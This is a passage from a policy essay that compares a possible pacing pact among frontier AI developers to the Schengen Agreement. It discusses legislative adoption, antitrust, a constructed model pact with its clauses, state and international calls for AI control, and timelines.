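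Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a way around some of this. She thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work must slow or stop when they appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. This makes joining easier, because neither country gives anything up until the signs appear, but it also makes leaving most tempting at that point. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the better strategy.

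Developers that publish their model weights, several of them Chinese, could join a pact on testing before release, but not one that required them to monitor or withdraw their models afterwards.

### Who would make the rules law?

The fourth premise is the weakest. The Schengen governments negotiated and signed the Treaty of Amsterdam themselves, and their parliaments ratified it. But the companies behind the White House accord have no vote at any stage in the making of an American law.

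The developers have unusual access to lawmakers. Khan notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. But by mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), so OpenAI's proposal was one among many. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving legal force to the accord the president signed, but he cannot enact a statute without Congress.

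Developers may also use their influence to prevent a law. The Schengen governments wanted their rules in the treaties, but a company may sign a pact hoping that legislators will then decide not to regulate it.

In some ways, a developers' pact could become law more easily than Schengen did. Any of the fifteen member states could have blocked Schengen's incorporation into EU law, while a California bill needs only a majority and the governor's signature. SB 53 became law without any developer having a vote. Voters can also press for legislation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Legislators may therefore adopt a pact's rules, but they decide which ones and when.

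The EU comes closest to having a procedure for this, because the Commission can give a code of practice general validity without a new statute. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace AI. But a code meant to explain the AI Act's existing duties probably could not contain a limit on progress.

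Better drafting could fix much of what is wrong with the other premises. Developers could choose a subject on which a few can start, share a laboratory so that common rules emerge, and let open-weight publishers join, but they cannot give themselves a seat in a legislature by drafting a better pact.

### Would the law keep the substance?

The founders' main bargain survived incorporation into EU law in 1999 because nothing could pass without their agreement. *Protocol (No 19)*, the current version of the Schengen protocol, still authorises the Schengen states to cooperate within the EU's institutions, and ordinary EU legislation cannot override it.

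Developers' promises have no such protection. California's SB 53 kept the safety framework but dropped the promise not to deploy a model whose risks remain too high. Congress could then remove what California kept if it overrode or suspended state laws, as the Senate and House drafts of 2026 would have done. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If a weaker federal law replaced the state laws, a promise that California had made binding could lose its legal force.

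### A model pact

The following pact is constructed here to show how the Schengen clauses might work between companies. No developer has proposed it.

Five developers sign a contract with one another and with an independent laboratory. Before any of them releases a frontier model, the laboratory tests whether the model can carry out cyberattacks and publishes a summary. Members also warn one another about serious incidents. The contract does not cover prices or release dates, which keeps the antitrust risk fairly low.

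| Clause | Schengen Convention | Model pact |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of law | Rules apply only if compatible with Community law | A term lapses wherever the law forbids it, and the rest stays in force |
| Accession | Open to Community members, if every party ratifies | Open to any developer that accepts the terms, without a vote by members |
| Replacement | Parties adapt their rules to later conventions among all Community members | A duty ends where a law at least as strict takes effect |
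| Safeguard | A state may restore checks for "a limited period" | A member may skip a test for 30 days in an emergency, and must publish its reasons |
| Readiness | No start until the preconditions are in place in all the signatory states | The pact starts once the laboratory confirms that three members are ready |

Companies must obey the law whether or not their contract mentions it, so the *priority clause* mainly determines which parts of the pact stay in force when one part conflicts with the law. If a court found that engineers were using the incident warnings to discuss release dates, the warnings would have to stop, but the tests would continue. The clause would not protect the companies from damages for what they had already done.

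*Accession* needs the biggest change. Copying the Schengen rule literally would let Google keep a competitor out, which might be illegal and would certainly look bad. In the model pact, the laboratory admits any developer that accepts the terms, and charges fees proportional to revenue so that a start-up can afford them.

The *replacement clause* affects what companies lobby for. The White House commitments of 2023 had a looser clause of this kind, so even a weak law could have ended them. Under the model pact, a member gains nothing from a law weaker than its promise. If Congress made the tests compulsory but did not mention incident warnings, the contractual duty to test would end but the duty to warn would remain. A member could still resign, so the contract requires a year's notice.

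A member might use the *safeguard* to release a model quickly because hospitals need it to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A competitor's release does not count as an emergency, because otherwise one careless company could free all the others from the pact's limits. Schengen governments judged their own emergencies and kept renewing their border checks, so here the laboratory, rather than the member, decides on any extension. If a member ignores the decision, the others can sue for breach of contract, but they would struggle to prove their losses. The members could agree on a fixed payment in advance, though American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty.

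The readiness condition let each Schengen founder delay the others, intentionally or not. Developers might use such a condition on purpose, since one that never declared itself ready could avoid the tests while remaining a signatory. Starting the pact with three members would prevent any one developer from delaying the rest, and the laboratory would publish the names of signatories not yet taking part.

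Article 141 of the Convention obliged the parties to re-examine the rules, at the request of any one of them, if they believed conditions had fundamentally changed. Such a clause seems even more useful for AI than for borders. Article 136 barred each state from abolishing border checks with an outside country unless the others agreed. Developers should not copy Article 136, because a promise not to deal with outsiders without their competitors' consent could amount to a boycott.

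These clauses would give a legislature tested rules to copy and would make a weak law less attractive to the companies, but none of them obliges the legislature to act.

### US states acting before Congress

California, New York and Illinois resemble the Schengen founders more closely than OpenAI or Google do, because states can make law. The three states arrived at similar rules without a treaty. The US Constitution requires the consent of Congress for some agreements between states, but a state can copy another state's statute without permission.

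California, New York and Illinois have much less control over what happens next than the Schengen states did. A new EU treaty could replace the Schengen states' rules only if those states ratified it, whereas Congress can override state laws even if the state legislatures object.

On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of the three state laws called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The developers would negotiate this pact jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The sponsors say they do not see it as a replacement for government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

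This reverses the usual order, since the people with the power to legislate were asking companies to make rules first. The request helps the case for a pact, because at least five legislators would presumably be receptive to a bill based on one. But they spoke only for themselves, and their request gives developers no protection from antitrust law. Fifteen days later, consumers sued four developers over an alleged agreement that was very similar.

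A California statute might protect a pacing agreement from federal antitrust law. Since 1943 the US Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation, and companies that follow such a policy can be immune if the state has clearly adopted it and actively supervises them. Nobody has tried this for AI, and a court might object to one state limiting competition for the whole country.

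### The call by 21 countries

The leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published their call for control of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. Stanciuc reports that the signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Spain, Australia and Singapore. They want testing before release to be mandatory, and outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they ask United Nations members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

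These governments could turn their own words into law, as the Schengen founders did. So far, though, the call is closer to the declaration Community leaders made at Fontainebleau in 1984, that border formalities should end, than to the Schengen Agreement signed a year later.

A more serious problem is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and the first two are home to most frontier developers. France and West Germany controlled the border they wanted to open, whereas most of the companies Germany and Canada want to regulate are under another government's jurisdiction.

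Governments can set conditions for access to their markets. The EU already does this with the AI Act, which developers must follow if they want European customers, wherever the developers are based. Schimmelfennig similarly argues that states outside an integrated market may lose foreign investment and come to regret staying out.

But customer countries can also be denied access. In August 2026 the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that users had abruptly lost access to two Anthropic models in June because of an American decision in which Europe had no say. Wilkinson and colleagues think worry about access to the best models has made such countries less keen on strict rules. A group that included most large markets outside the US and China would be harder to cut off, because developers would lose too many customers.

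Even a binding treaty may impose few duties on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions the paper examined had negotiated or signed the convention, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

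*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private governance organisations work across borders more easily than governments do. This favours a developers' pact. The pact could apply to the same model in Toronto and Berlin from the day of signing, but it would not help with a company that refuses to sign.

### Fourteen years or sixteen months?

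The Schengen Agreement took almost fourteen years to go from signature to EU law. If frontier AI needs binding rules within two or three years, that path would be too slow.

California enacted SB 53 only about sixteen months after the Seoul commitments of May 2024. This is good evidence that a legislature can act quickly, but the whole process took longer than sixteen months. Companies began publishing frameworks two years before SB 53, and California's legislators were already working on SB 1047 before the Seoul summit. SB 53 also passed quickly partly because it required what the leading companies already did. Illinois, which asked for more, will not require its first audits until 2028.

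Schengen's fourteen years also had three stages. The five states spent five years negotiating the Convention and nearly five more preparing to apply it, mainly by building the database. Moving the rules into EU law took another four. Developers could skip much of the last stage if a legislature copied their rules. The preparation would be harder to shorten, even with a statutory deadline, because there are not yet enough reliable tests for dangerous capabilities or enough qualified auditors.

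A pact can do some good before a law takes effect. The Schengen founders began waving cars through the day after they signed. A developers' pact could likewise start with incident warnings and add tests as they become reliable, though members could leave at any time until there is a law.

A crisis could speed up the move from pact to binding rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only after a crisis, and recommend preparing treaty texts in advance. A pact that developers had already tried out would be a useful draft. France and West Germany signed the Saarbrücken Agreement five months after the lorry blockade. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments also took five months to adopt a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the safety of power plants, until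 1994.
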